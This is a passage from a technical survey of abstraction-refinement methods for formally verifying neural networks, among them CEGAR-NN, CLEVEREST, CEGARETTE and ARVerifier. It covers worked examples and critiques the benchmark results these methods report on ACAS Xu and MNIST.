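To measure the gain, Elboher and colleagues compared AR⁴ with CEGAR-NN on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They checked 4 safety properties and 20 robustness properties on each network, 1,080 queries in total, with a limit of two hours per query. They counted two runs that finished within five seconds of each other as a tie.

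| | 900 robustness queries | 180 safety queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by AR⁴ | 805 | 173 |
| Solved by CEGAR-NN | 784 | 171 |
| Solved only by AR⁴ | 26 | 2 |
| Solved only by CEGAR-NN | 5 | 0 |
| AR⁴ faster | 160 | 28 |
| CEGAR-NN faster | 95 | 24 |
| Average search tree states, AR⁴ | 6.08 | 3.57 |
| Average search tree states, CEGAR-NN | 7.65 | 4.98 |

AR⁴ timed out on 102 queries, 18.4% fewer than CEGAR-NN's 125. Nearly all of the improvement came from robustness queries. On the safety queries, AR⁴ solved two more than CEGAR-NN and was faster about as often as it was slower. The two methods tied on more than 600 of the 1,080 queries.

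The search trees were very small, which may explain why the gain was modest. CEGAR-NN visited 7.2 states per query on average, and AR⁴ visited 5.6, or 21.5% fewer. The averages appear to cover only the queries that each tool solved, so they leave out the long searches where reuse could have saved the most.

AR⁴ also spends time on bookkeeping, which took an average of 82 seconds per query out of 885, or about 9%. Elboher and colleagues blame this overhead for the queries on which AR⁴ was slower and suggest implementing unit propagation more efficiently. Restoring neurons in a fixed order may also have slowed AR⁴, but the experiment does not separate that effect from the others.

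The comparison did not include Marabou without merging, so it does not show whether residual reasoning makes the loop competitive with its backend on robustness queries. In the original CEGAR-NN experiments, plain Marabou solved 88 more robustness queries than CEGAR-NN.

### Attacking the smaller network

Residual reasoning reduces the computation in the next backend call, whereas CLEVEREST is designed to avoid the call. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds on the observation that coarse networks usually have many counterexamples, so finding one rarely requires a complete search. An adversarial attack, which looks for an input that makes a network fail, can often find a counterexample in a fraction of a second.

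The attack runs on the smaller network N′, inside the CEGAR-NN loop:

1. Build N′ by merging neurons.
2. Attack N′. If the attack finds an input x that violates the property on N′, evaluate the original network N at x.
3. If x also violates the property on N, it is a genuine counterexample, so report SAT and stop. The backend has not run at all.
4. If x is spurious, use it to refine N′ and return to step 2, again without calling the backend.
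5. If the attack finds nothing, give N′ to the backend and treat its answer as CEGAR-NN does, returning to step 2 after any refinement.

CLEVEREST uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. It starts at a random allowed input and calculates, for each input coordinate, whether increasing it would raise or lower the output. It then moves every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the output:

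x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇y(x))),

where ∇y is the gradient of the output and "clip" moves any coordinate that has left the allowed range back to its edge. In the experiments, α was a quarter of each input's range, and the attack made ten steps from each of ten random starting points. Zhao and colleagues define a more general function to maximise for properties with several conditions on the output. With a single condition y > c, it leads to the same steps until y reaches c.

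The three-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how this saves a call. Its fully merged version is 12R(4x₁ − x₂), the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the query is whether y can exceed 35. If the attack starts at (0.6, 0.5), the merged network outputs 22.8. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ both raise the output, so with α = 0.25 the attack moves next to (0.85, 0.25). The output there is 37.8, so the attack finds a violation in one step.

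The original network outputs only 15 at this point, so the counterexample is spurious. Refinement splits off v₁, as it did for the counterexample (1, 0), and the highest output falls to 33. Every further attack fails as a result, so CLEVEREST calls the backend, which returns UNSAT. CLEVEREST needs one backend call for this query, compared with two for CEGAR-NN.

Many verifiers try an attack before they start a proof. Kaulen and colleagues report, for example, that NNV first samples inputs in search of a counterexample and begins its analysis only if it finds none. When a property holds, attacking the original network wastes time because no counterexample exists. An attack on N′ can still find spurious counterexamples, and each one shows where N′ needs more detail.

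### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack can refute a property by finding an input that violates it, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. A failed attack does not prove the property, because it shows only that the inputs it tried do not violate it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, similarly distinguishes auditing methods, which search for adversarial examples, from verification methods, which rule them out.

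With ten starting points and ten steps from each, CLEVEREST's attack tries about 100 inputs out of infinitely many. It can also get stuck where the gradient is zero. In the merged network 12R(4x₁ − x₂), the sum entering the neuron at (0.1, 0.9) is −0.5, so the neuron is inactive and both the output and its gradient are 0. An attack that starts there never moves, although the output reaches 48 elsewhere. Random restarts make such failures less likely but cannot rule them out.

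CLEVEREST reports UNSAT only when the backend has proved it, because an attack can fail even when the property is false. Every property that holds therefore needs at least one backend call. The attack affects only the loop's running time, not its soundness or completeness.

As refinement continues, N′ gets closer to N and its spurious counterexamples become rarer, so the attack becomes more likely to miss those that remain. If the backend finds one that the attack missed, the loop refines N′ and tries the attack again.

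### Results on properties that hold

Zhao and colleagues tested CLEVEREST on the ACAS Xu queries from the CEGAR-NN paper, with Marabou as the backend and a limit of three hours per query. The 90 queries about advising "clear of conflict" were all UNSAT, so each one requires a proof.

CEGAR-NN and CLEVEREST were each run with two ways of building the first network: abstraction to saturation, and a new rule that stops merging when an attack succeeds.

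| Merging rule | Tool | Solved | Backend calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | CEGAR-NN | 41 | 2.24 |
| Saturation | CLEVEREST | 61 | 1.09 |
| Attack-guided | CEGAR-NN | 55 | 2.49 |
| Attack-guided | CLEVEREST | 62 | 1.00 |

With attack-guided merging, CLEVEREST never needed more than one call, the minimum for a proof. On the queries that both tools solved, it was 1.64 times as fast as CEGAR-NN on average. With saturation, it was only 1.09 times as fast and was faster on barely more than half of the queries.

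These speedups are small compared with the difference in time between an attack and a verification. Attacks averaged 0.26 seconds per query, while CEGAR-NN's verification averaged 1,007 seconds. But CEGAR-NN averaged fewer than two and a half verification calls per query, and CLEVEREST cannot remove the last one. CEGAR-NN needed so few calls because its implementation often restores many neurons in one refinement, until the counterexample no longer violates the property. Zhao and colleagues report that the average time on shared queries fell by 42%, from 3,584 seconds for the original CEGAR-NN with saturation to 2,076 seconds for CLEVEREST with attack-guided merging.

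The large gap in solved queries under saturation has another cause. On 28 queries, Marabou reported UNSAT for a merged network that did have a violation. Zhao and colleagues confirmed these errors with a second complete verifier, and some of the developers of Marabou and CEGAR-NN traced them to networks with both very small and very large weights. Merging adds up outgoing weights, so heavily merged networks are likely to have this problem. Zhao and colleagues did not count these queries as solved. All 90 properties hold, so the answers were correct for the original networks, but the proofs were invalid, and Marabou could have given the same answer for a property that fails.

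CLEVEREST avoided these errors because the attack found violations on the faulty networks before Marabou could check them. The comparison under attack-guided merging, where neither tool produced errors, therefore better measures how much time the attack saved. The errors also cast some doubt on the original CEGAR-NN experiment, which reported 58 solved queries from this set using saturation. If its version of Marabou had the same fault, some of those proofs were invalid too.

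### Results on properties that fail

The other 900 queries concern the robustness of ACAS Xu networks at δ = 0.1. Both tools used attack-guided merging. CLEVEREST solved 877 and CEGAR-NN solved 860. CLEVEREST was faster on every query that both solved, by a factor of 29.5 on average.

Almost none of these networks were robust at the chosen points, so their queries were SAT, and CLEVEREST usually found a genuine counterexample without calling the backend. This explains why the speedup was much larger than on the "clear of conflict" queries.

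However, CLEVEREST's speedup might have looked smaller against a different baseline. Attack-guided merging first attacks the original network and leaves it unmerged if the attack succeeds. According to the published algorithm, CEGAR-NN then passes this network to Marabou, which has to search for a violation even though the attack has just found one. CLEVEREST attacks the same network again and accepts the result. Attacking the original network once, before any merging, might have given most of the same speedup, but Zhao and colleagues did not include that comparison.

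Their finding also changes how to read the earlier CEGAR-NN results on these 900 queries. In the CEGAR-NN paper, Elboher and colleagues expected robustness queries to be UNSAT for small δ, and called their choice of 0.1 arbitrary. If nearly all the queries were SAT, the median time of 0.026 seconds mostly reflects how quickly the loop found genuine counterexamples. The final networks, which averaged 104.4 nodes, were then usually sufficient to find a violation, which is weaker evidence that networks of that size are sufficient for a proof.

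Finding the largest δ at which a network remains robust involves both kinds of query. A binary search tests one value of δ at a time and halves the remaining interval after each answer. Zhao and colleagues ran 20 such searches on one ACAS Xu network, each limited to six hours. CLEVEREST completed 67 steps in total, compared with 24 for CEGAR-NN. The gain varied widely across the five input points. Around one point, CLEVEREST averaged 5.75 steps per search and CEGAR-NN averaged 1, while around another, both tools completed only one step in every search.

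## How CEGARETTE changes the property along with the network

Merging raises the network's output, but CEGAR-NN, NARv, residual reasoning and CLEVEREST compare the higher output with the original threshold c. CEGARETTE, short for "CEGAR enhanced by tightening", also raises the threshold to offset part of the increase. Cohen and colleagues published the method at the LPAR logic conference in 2023. CEGARETTE uses CEGAR-NN's merge and split operators and changes only the query sent to the backend.

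### Raising the threshold

Suppose that merging raises the output by at least d on every input that P allows:

N(x) ≤ N′(x) − d.

If N′ never exceeds c + d, then N never exceeds c. The loop can therefore check whether N′(x) > c + d instead of whether N′(x) > c. This rules out some spurious counterexamples without restoring any neurons.

Cohen and colleagues use bound propagation to find a safe value for d. Let l be a guaranteed lower limit on the output of N′ and u a guaranteed upper limit on the output of N, both over the inputs that P allows. Then

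d = max(0, l − u).

This is sound because N′(x) is at least l and N(x) is at most u, so N′(x) − N(x) is at least l − u. The difference is also never negative, because N′ is an over-approximation.

Their example is the earlier network N(x) = 3R(10x) + 4R(x) with 20 ≤ x ≤ 21. Merging turns it into N′(x) = 7R(10x). The query is whether the output can exceed 800. Interval bounds give the exact output ranges here, 680 to 714 for N and 1,400 to 1,470 for N′.

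So d = 1,400 − 714 = 686, and the threshold rises from 800 to 1,486. The output of N′ never exceeds 1,470, so the backend returns UNSAT in the first round. CEGAR-NN keeps the threshold at 800, receives a spurious counterexample and has to return to N.

The rest of the loop works as in CEGAR-NN, except that CEGARETTE recomputes d for the new network after each refinement. It still checks each counterexample on N against the original c. The loop still terminates, because once N′ computes the same function as N, a lower limit on its output cannot exceed an upper limit on the same output, so d = 0 and the backend receives the original property.

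### What the higher threshold can prove

In this example, the upper bound on the original network's output is 714, which is below 800. This proves the property before the backend runs, so the merged network is unnecessary.

The same is true of every proof that depends on the higher threshold, if the program follows the algorithm as Cohen and colleagues print it. There are three cases:

| Case | Query on N′ | Effect of the higher threshold |
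|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | Same as in CEGAR-NN | None |
| d > 0 and u > c | Every allowed input satisfies it | None, because no proof is possible |
| d > 0 and u ≤ c | Can be SAT or UNSAT | Can give a proof, but u has already proved the property |

In the second case, l = u + d, which is greater than c + d. The output of N′ is never below l, so it exceeds both the new threshold and the old one on every allowed input. CEGAR-NN's query would therefore have been just as uninformative. With c = 700, for example, the new threshold is 1,386 and the output of N′ is at least 1,400, so the backend can return any x between 20 and 21 with either threshold.

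In the third case, N(x) ≤ u ≤ c for every allowed x, which is the property itself.

To see that this argument applies to every proof, let M be the highest output of N′. If d is positive and the query is UNSAT, then M ≤ c + l − u, which rearranges to u ≤ c − (M − l). Since M is at least l, u ≤ c.

u depends only on N and P, so it is the same in every round. If u ≤ c, computing the bound once settles the query without calling the backend. If u > c, raising the threshold cannot help in any round, and CEGARETTE can differ from CEGAR-NN only by chance, for instance because the backend returns a different counterexample.

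In its first round, CEGARETTE can fail to prove a property that the bound on N already proves. With c = 750, the new threshold is 750 + 686 = 1,436. N′ reaches 1,470 at x = 21, so the backend can return that input as a counterexample. The counterexample is spurious because N(21) = 714, which is below 750. The loop then restores the original network and calls the backend again. In this example, the bound on N proves the property for every c of at least 714. The first round of CEGARETTE proves it only if c is at least 784, and the first round of CEGAR-NN only if c is at least 1,470.

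Checking once before the loop whether u ≤ c, and reporting UNSAT if so, would therefore give every benefit of the higher threshold without these extra rounds.

### When refinement lowers the threshold

Refining the network can lower both its output and the threshold, and the threshold can fall by more than the output. Cohen and colleagues define a refined query as one that still over-approximates the original query and is at least as close to it as the query it replaces, so that it is UNSAT whenever the earlier one is. They prove that their algorithm meets the first condition, but they do not prove the second, which can fail.

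Consider three inc neurons with an input between 0 and 1:

v₁ = R(2 − x), v₂ = R(1), v₃ = R(3), y = v₁ + v₂ + v₃.

The output is 6 − x, and c is 6. Merging all three neurons gives one neuron with the largest incoming weight, 0, and the largest bias, 3, so the output is the constant 3R(3) = 9. Then l = 9, u = 6 and d = 3, so the threshold is 9 and the query is UNSAT.

Splitting off v₁ gives R(2 − x) + 2R(3) = 8 − x, which is closer to the original on every input. But the lower limit of its output is 7, so d falls to 1 and the threshold falls to 7. At x = 0, the refined network outputs 8, which is above the threshold, so this input is a spurious counterexample. The coarser network had no spurious counterexamples because its output was constant, and the formula for d works best when the output of N′ varies little.

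CEGARETTE would have stopped at the coarser network here, but the example shows that refinement can add spurious counterexamples even when it makes the network more accurate. Soundness is unaffected because each query still over-approximates the original.

### A better estimate of the increase

The weakness lies in the formula for d rather than in raising the threshold. The formula compares the lowest possible output of N′ with the highest possible output of N, although these usually occur at different inputs. In the running example, N′(x) − N(x) = 70x − 34x = 36x, which is at least 720 on the allowed range, but the formula gives only 686.

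A bound on the difference could prove properties that the bound on N cannot. For example, the small network R(x) + 2R(−x) with −1 ≤ x ≤ 3 has a maximum output of 3 but an interval bound of 5. Adding two constant neurons, R(1) and R(3), raises the maximum output to 7 and the interval bound to u = 9. Merging only the constant neurons then replaces their sum of 4 with 6, which raises the output by exactly 2 at every input.

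Suppose that c = 8. The bound u = 9 is too loose to prove the property. The lower limit on N′ is 6, so the printed formula gives d = max(0, 6 − 9) = 0, and the merged network's output of 9 at x = 3 is a spurious counterexample. However, both networks contain R(x) + 2R(−x), and subtracting one network from the other cancels this part and shows that the true increase is 2. The threshold can then rise to 10. The merged network's output never exceeds 9, so the backend returns UNSAT.

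For larger networks, this approach would require computing bounds on two networks at once and tracking the differences between them from layer to layer. Cohen and colleagues leave other ways of tightening the property to future work.

### Three ways of computing the bounds

Cohen and colleagues tested three bounding methods on ACAS Xu robustness queries. The first was plain interval bound propagation (IBP). The second was symbolic bound tightening (SBT), which writes each neuron's bounds as linear expressions in the inputs where it can, so that related terms can cancel. The third was DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron's value between two linear functions of the neurons before it.

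*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) gives the linear functions that bound a ReLU neuron's output. If the sum z entering the neuron lies between −a and b, with a and b positive, then its output R(z) is at most b(z + a)/(a + b) and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1.

The small network R(x) + 2R(−x) shows what this gains. For −1 ≤ x ≤ 3, the upper lines for its two neurons are 3(x + 1)/4 and (3 − x)/4, so

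y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4 + 2(3 − x)/4 = (x + 9)/4 ≤ 3.

This is the exact maximum, whereas plain intervals gave 5. Proving that y never exceeds 4 therefore required a case split with intervals, but not with the linear bounds.

CEGARETTE finished 397 of the 900 ACAS Xu queries with IBP and timed out on 463, which leaves 40 unaccounted for. It finished 851 with SBT and timed out on 49, and it finished 833 with DeepPoly and timed out on 67. Cohen and colleagues attribute the poor result with IBP to loose bounds, which led to many spurious counterexamples, and they chose SBT for the remaining experiments.

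CEGAR-NN also finished exactly 397 of these queries. This match would follow from the derivation if the interval bounds were so loose that d was always 0, because CEGARETTE would then send the backend the same queries as CEGAR-NN. The increase from 397 to 851 is harder to explain.

### Results against CEGAR-NN

The main comparison used ACAS Xu and three MNIST classifiers, with Marabou as the backend. For ACAS Xu, Cohen and colleagues checked 20 robustness properties from the CEGAR-NN experiments on all 45 networks, with a limit of two hours per query. The MNIST classifiers had 144 hidden neurons in 5 layers, 320 in 6 layers and 224 in 15 layers, and each classified at least 95% of the test images correctly. The limit for MNIST queries was three days.

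To create the MNIST queries, Cohen and colleagues chose 30 images at random and seven values of δ between 0.001 and 0.1. For each combination of image and δ, they tried 10,000 random inputs within δ of the image and discarded the query if the network misclassified any of them.

| Benchmark | Finished by CEGAR-NN | Finished by CEGARETTE | Timeouts, CEGAR-NN | Timeouts, CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
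| ACAS Xu | 397 | 851 | 501 | 49 |
| MNIST-1 (5 layers) | 396 | 576 | 268 | 88 |
| MNIST-2 (6 layers) | 230 | 718 | 716 | 228 |
| MNIST-3 (15 layers) | 595 | 529 | 101 | 167 |
| Total | 1,618 | 2,674 | 1,586 | 532 |

CEGARETTE finished 1,056 more queries than CEGAR-NN, an increase of 65%. Nearly all the net gain came from ACAS Xu and MNIST-2. On MNIST-3, the deepest network, CEGARETTE finished 66 fewer.

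Some of the published counts are inconsistent. Cohen and colleagues report 1,506 timeouts in total for CEGAR-NN, but the four rows add up to 1,586. They also report running 653, 797 and 560 MNIST queries, but their results cover 664, 946 and 696. Thirty images and seven values of δ make only 210 combinations per network, so each combination probably produced several queries, perhaps one for each wrong digit. These discrepancies are too small to reverse the overall result, but they make the experiment hard to reconstruct.

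On the queries that both tools finished, the comparison is closer:

| Benchmark | CEGAR-NN faster | CEGARETTE faster | CEGAR-NN needed fewer refinements | CEGARETTE needed fewer refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 272 | 115 | 73 | 2 |
| MNIST-1 | 127 | 252 | 1 | 283 |
| MNIST-2 | 83 | 134 | 0 | 133 |
| MNIST-3 | 195 | 263 | 6 | 51 |
| Total | 677 | 764 | 80 | 469 |

Cohen and colleagues describe the last two totals as an improvement of 586.25% in refinement steps. That figure is the ratio 469/80, which compares the number of queries on which each tool needed fewer steps, so it doesn't show how many steps CEGARETTE saved. They calculate their 12.85% improvement in speed differently, as the percentage by which 764 exceeds 677. The same method would give 486% for refinement steps.

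The speed figure also counts the queries on which each tool was faster, so it does not show how much faster either tool was. On ACAS Xu, CEGAR-NN was faster more than twice as often as CEGARETTE and almost always needed as few refinement steps or fewer. CEGARETTE's advantage there therefore comes entirely from queries that CEGAR-NN did not finish.

### How much a bound check could explain

Much of the gain on MNIST could plausibly have come from the bound on the original network. Many of the queries allowed only tiny changes to each pixel, and narrow input ranges produce tight bounds. Narrow ranges also make a positive d more likely, because l can exceed u only if every possible output of N′ is above every possible output of N. CEGARETTE needed fewer refinements than CEGAR-NN on 467 MNIST queries and more on 7, which is consistent with the case where u ≤ c and the higher threshold removes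 spurious counterexamples.

CEGAR-NN never benefits from this bound because it sends its backend only merged networks, whose outputs are higher. But Marabou can benefit when it verifies the original network directly. Shmuel and Katz describe how verifiers tighten every neuron's limits before the first case split and after each split. Marabou uses DeepPoly for this by default. If the limits contradict the query, the answer is UNSAT and no search is necessary.

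Better bounds can improve verification substantially even without merging neurons. Shmuel and Katz extended Marabou with bounds that relate several neurons to one another, but only for a small subset of neurons where these bounds seemed likely to help. On MNIST robustness queries, this version solved 49% more queries than standard Marabou and reduced the running time by 17%.

The comparison with CEGAR-NN therefore needs two more baselines, which Cohen and colleagues did not test: Marabou on the original network, and CEGAR-NN with a check of whether u ≤ c before the loop. They used only CEGAR-NN because earlier work had shown that abstraction often improves on direct verification. But in the original CEGAR-NN experiments, Marabou alone solved 893 of the 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, with a limit of 20 hours instead of two.

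The ACAS Xu gain is harder to explain. A bound check can only prove properties that hold, but Zhao and colleagues found that almost all 900 robustness queries from the CEGAR-NN paper were SAT at δ = 0.1, meaning the property did not hold. Cohen and colleagues do not state the δ they used for ACAS Xu. If their queries were the same, u was greater than c on almost all of them, so neither raising the threshold nor a preliminary bound check would account for the 454 additional queries.

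Part of the gap may come from an unusually weak result for CEGAR-NN. In the residual reasoning experiments, CEGAR-NN solved 784 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries with the same two-hour limit, almost twice as many as the 397 it solved in the CEGARETTE experiments. Although Cohen and colleagues took their merging and splitting code from the residual reasoning project, differences in hardware, backend or settings may have caused the drop. CEGARETTE's 851 solved queries are 67 more than the earlier CEGAR-NN result.

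Besides the threshold, the bounding settings may have affected how Marabou tightened bounds during its own search, since SBT and DeepPoly were already part of Marabou. That would help with SAT queries too, because tighter bounds let Marabou rule out branches with no solution sooner. It would also explain why DeepPoly finished 18 fewer queries than SBT despite its better precision, since computing bounds after every case split could take a substantial part of the two-hour limit. Computing them only once per round should take little of it on such small networks.

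To test these explanations, we would need to know which Marabou settings each configuration used and whether the program computes d from separate limits on the two networks, as printed. Recording u, l and c for every query would then show how often d was positive and how many queries the bound on N had already settled.

The loss on MNIST-3 also needs an explanation, since raising the threshold can never turn an UNSAT answer into SAT for any given merged network. A higher threshold may make counterexamples harder to find. In the running example with c = 750, every input between 20 and 21 is a counterexample for CEGAR-NN, but only those above about 20.5 are for CEGARETTE. In a network with 15 layers, the backend may search for a long time before finding one of the few that remain, and that one may be spurious.

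## How ARVerifier chooses merges by neuron similarity

ARVerifier tries to build a better first abstract network and leaves the property unchanged. In *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) keep NARv's two classes, inc and dec, and the merge rule shared by all these methods. They change which neurons merge, when merging stops and which neurons refinement restores. They think NARv uses too little information to choose merges and that its dependency graph restricts refinement too much.

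### The similarity score

For two neurons j and k of the same class in hidden layer i, the similarity score is

NS(j, k) = IS(j, k) · 2^i / (SVD(j, k) · WD(j, k)).

ARVerifier merges the pair with the highest score, then repeats. The score has four parts:

- IS, the interval similarity, is the length of the overlap between the two neurons' ranges, divided by the length of the range that covers both. It is 1 if the ranges are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The limits come from DeepPoly.
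- SVD, the specific value difference, is the sum of |j(x) − k(x)| over a set X of sample inputs.
- WD, the weight difference, is the sum of |w(r, j) − w(r, k)| over all neurons r in the preceding layer.
- The factor 2^i favours layers further from the input.

An invented example shows how these parts work together. Suppose the first hidden layer has three inc neurons, x₁ lies between 0 and 2, and x₂ lies between 0 and 0.1:

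a = R(x₁ + x₂), b = R(2x₁ + x₂), c = R(x₁ + 4x₂), y = a + b + c.

The sample inputs are (2, 0.1), where the neurons have the values 2.1, 4.1 and 2.4, and (1, 0), where they have the values 1, 2 and 1.

| Pair | IS | SVD | WD | NS | Highest output after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2.1/4.1 = 0.51 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0.34 | 10.6 |
| a and c | 2.1/2.4 = 0.88 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 3 | 1.94 | 8.9 |

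The original network's highest output is 8.6, so merging a and c loses much less accuracy than merging a and b, and ARVerifier selects a and c. CEGAR-NN would merge a and b, because their weights differ by at most 1, while those of a and c differ by as much as 3. NARv would also merge a and b, since it estimates a loss of 0.53 for that merge, 1.05 for freezing a and 1.58 for merging a and c. Both methods overestimate the effect of the difference in the weights from x₂. Because x₂ is never more than 0.1, that difference changes the neuron's value by at most 0.3.

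The score can also be badly wrong, because SVD compares the two neurons only with each other, not with the neuron that replaces them. Suppose the inc neurons are R(x₂ − 2x₁) and R(x₁ − 2x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Both are inactive at (1, 1), so if this is the only sample, SVD is 0. The formula then divides by zero, and a program that replaced the zero with a tiny number would rate the pair as almost perfectly similar. Yet the merged neuron is R(x₁ + x₂), which is 2 at (1, 1). WD causes the same problem when two neurons have equal incoming weights but different biases. Liu, Dong and colleagues do not say how their program handles zeros.

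Like the rules in CEGAR-NN and NARv, the score leaves out outgoing weights.

### Why later layers merge first

Because of the factor 2^i, a pair in the sixth hidden layer scores 32 times as high as an otherwise identical pair in the first. The factor favors later layers because an error in an early layer passes through every layer after it and can grow on the way. A merge also changes values only in later layers, so starting near the output leaves fewer limits to recompute.

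This order has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. As the NARv example showed, merging the earlier of two adjacent layers first can give a more accurate network. Prioritizing later layers limits how far errors spread, but it can therefore produce looser weights between layers.

### Sample inputs from an attack

The sample inputs in X also determine when merging stops, as in CEGAR-NN's indicator-guided abstraction. CEGAR-NN and NARv usually pick these inputs at random. ARVerifier instead runs projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that CLEVEREST uses, on the original network and keeps the inputs that PGD visits.

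Merging tends to stop too late if it is checked on random inputs. At most of them the original output is far below c, so the smaller network's output can rise a long way there before it reaches c. By then it may already exceed c at the inputs where the original output is highest, and the backend will find a spurious counterexample. PGD moves towards those inputs, so checking the inputs it finds reveals the problem sooner.

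The three-neuron network from the CEGAR-NN sections shows the difference:

y = 5R(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3R(4x₁ − x₂) + 4R(2x₁ − 3x₂),

with inputs between 0 and 1 and c = 35. Suppose the random sample is (0.5, 0.5). The original network outputs 4.5 there and the fully merged network, 12R(4x₁ − x₂), outputs 18, so the sample never stops the merging. Starting from the same point with a step size of 0.25, PGD visits (0.75, 0.25) and then (1, 0), where the original outputs are 12.5 and 25. The fully merged network outputs 48 at (1, 0), which shows that the second merge went too far. Without that merge, the highest output is 30, and the backend would prove the property in the first round.

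That proof requires undoing the last merge, and Liu, Dong and colleagues do not mention doing so. If ARVerifier keeps that merge, as CEGAR-NN and NARv do, better samples bring the first network closer to one that allows a proof, but the first round still cannot produce one.

Earlier experiments suggest that a few attack runs are enough to find good samples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers from many random starting points. The loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps. For each of five images per dataset, 100,000 restarts ended at similar losses without extreme outliers, although the end points were about as far apart as random points. Different runs can therefore find varied inputs that are all close to the worst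 case. Mądry and colleagues caution that isolated inputs with a much higher loss may still exist.

The attack is also limited because it looks for inputs where the original network's output is high, so its samples may miss the inputs where merging raises the output most. CLEVEREST's attack-guided merging avoids this by attacking the smaller network, but it has to repeat the attack as merging proceeds.

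Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the new PGD inputs with random inputs by running ARVerifier on two MNIST networks, with Verinet as the backend and nothing else changed. ARVerifier ran faster with PGD inputs on most queries. The paper plots the individual times but doesn't give an average saving. The test also doesn't isolate the inputs' effect on the stopping rule, because the same inputs are used, through SVD, to compute the similarity score and so also affect which neurons merge.

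### Choosing which neurons to restore

When a counterexample x is spurious, ARVerifier scores each original neuron v that a merged neuron v̄ replaces:

Σ_r |r(x) · (w̄(r, v̄) − w(r, v))| · Σ_s |w̄(v̄, s) − w(v, s)| · 1/2^i,

where w and w̄ are the weights before and after merging, r ranges over the neurons in the preceding layer and s over those in the next. The first sum measures how much the changed incoming weights matter on this input. The second measures the change in the outgoing weights. ARVerifier restores the neuron with the highest score, and refinement aims to bring the output at x down to c or below.

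The factor 1/2^i gives earlier layers more weight, because a correction there affects every layer that follows. If later layers merge first, the merges in earlier layers are usually the most recent, so restoring earlier layers first also roughly reverses the merging order.

NARv uses its dependency graph to enforce a suitable merging order, whereas ARVerifier gives later layers priority without enforcing a strict order. Liu, Dong and colleagues state that refinement never raises the output, but they give no proof. The claim would hold if merging always went strictly from the last layer to the first and the program recomputed the weights in the same way after each split. Without that strict order, a split could still raise the output, as in the NARv counterexample, where it rose from 8x to 10x. As in CEGAR-NN, this would slow the loop down without making it unsound.

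The outgoing-weight factor has a more practical flaw. A merged neuron's outgoing weight is the sum of the outgoing weights in its group, so subtracting v's own weight leaves the sum of the other neurons' weights. But the error from replacing v with v̄ is proportional to v's own weight.

In the fully merged three-neuron network, the counterexample (1, 0) gives v₁ a score of 3 · (12 − 5)/2 = 10.5, v₂ a score of 0 and v₃ a score of 2 · (12 − 4)/2 = 8. ARVerifier therefore restores v₁, as CEGAR-NN does. Suppose instead that v₁ has an outgoing weight of 50 rather than 5, making the merged neuron's weight 57. The score of v₁ is still 10.5, but that of v₃ rises to 2 · (57 − 4)/2 = 53, so ARVerifier restores v₃. This lowers the output at (1, 0) only from 228 to 220, while restoring v₁ would lower it to 78, close to the original network's 70. CEGAR-NN would still restore v₁.

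### Results with three backends

Liu, Dong and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, Verinet and Marabou with and without ARVerifier on 336 queries, with a 30-minute limit per query. Of these, 186 checked safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The other 150 checked robustness around 25 images on three MNIST classifiers with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons. Only α,β-CROWN had a GPU.

Each cell gives the number of queries solved, followed by the average time in seconds:

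| Network and δ | α,β-CROWN alone | With ARVerifier | Verinet alone | With ARVerifier | Marabou alone | With ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 (7.88) | 186 (9.52) | 186 (6.18) | 186 (10.82) | 180 (147) | 183 (126) |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.02 | 25 (0.39) | 25 (2.18) | 25 (0.15) | 25 (3.21) | 25 (34.6) | 25 (58.7) |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.05 | 25 (0.31) | 25 (3.26) | 25 (1.45) | 25 (5.69) | 20 (720) | 25 (523) |
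| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.02 | 25 (1.26) | 25 (5.37) | 24 (75.8) | 25 (50.4) | 22 (279) | 23 (241) |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.05 | 19 (497) | 21 (421) | 11 (1,024) | 16 (896) | 7 (1,435) | 11 (1,310) |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.02 | 24 (77.0) | 25 (51.8) | 21 (290) | 23 (176) | 14 (997) | 16 (884) |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.05 | 12 (941) | 16 (838) | 10 (1,094) | 15 (845) | 4 (1,594) | 5 (1,454) |

ARVerifier raised the total number of solved queries from 316 to 323 for α,β-CROWN, from 302 to 315 for Verinet and from 272 to 288 for Marabou. It reduced their total times by 11.61%, 18.70% and 12.20%, respectively.

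The averages fit a count in which every timeout costs the full 1,800 seconds. Subtracting the timeouts shows where the savings came from:

| Backend | Total time alone | Total with ARVerifier | Time on solved queries alone | Time on solved queries with ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39,399 s | 34,826 s | 3,399 s | 11,426 s |
| Verinet | 63,279 s | 51,445 s | 2,079 s | 13,645 s |
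| Marabou | 153,893 s | 135,125 s | 38,693 s | 48,725 s |

The time spent on solved queries rose with every backend. For α,β-CROWN it more than tripled, but seven fewer timeouts saved 12,600 seconds. ARVerifier therefore helped mainly by finishing some hard queries within the half-hour limit, and the percentages depend on that limit. They may understate the benefit for queries that would have taken the backend many hours on its own. With a much shorter limit, ARVerifier might have lost its advantage. Ladner and colleagues report, for example, that the 2026 competition allowed an average of 30 seconds per query on networks with seven layers of 250 neurons.

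The α,β-CROWN baseline may also be weak. Liu, Dong and colleagues ran the tool with default settings here, although they left it out of their separate comparison with NARv and CEGAR-NN because it needs manual tuning for each network size. In the competition, which α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, each tool's developers supply its settings.

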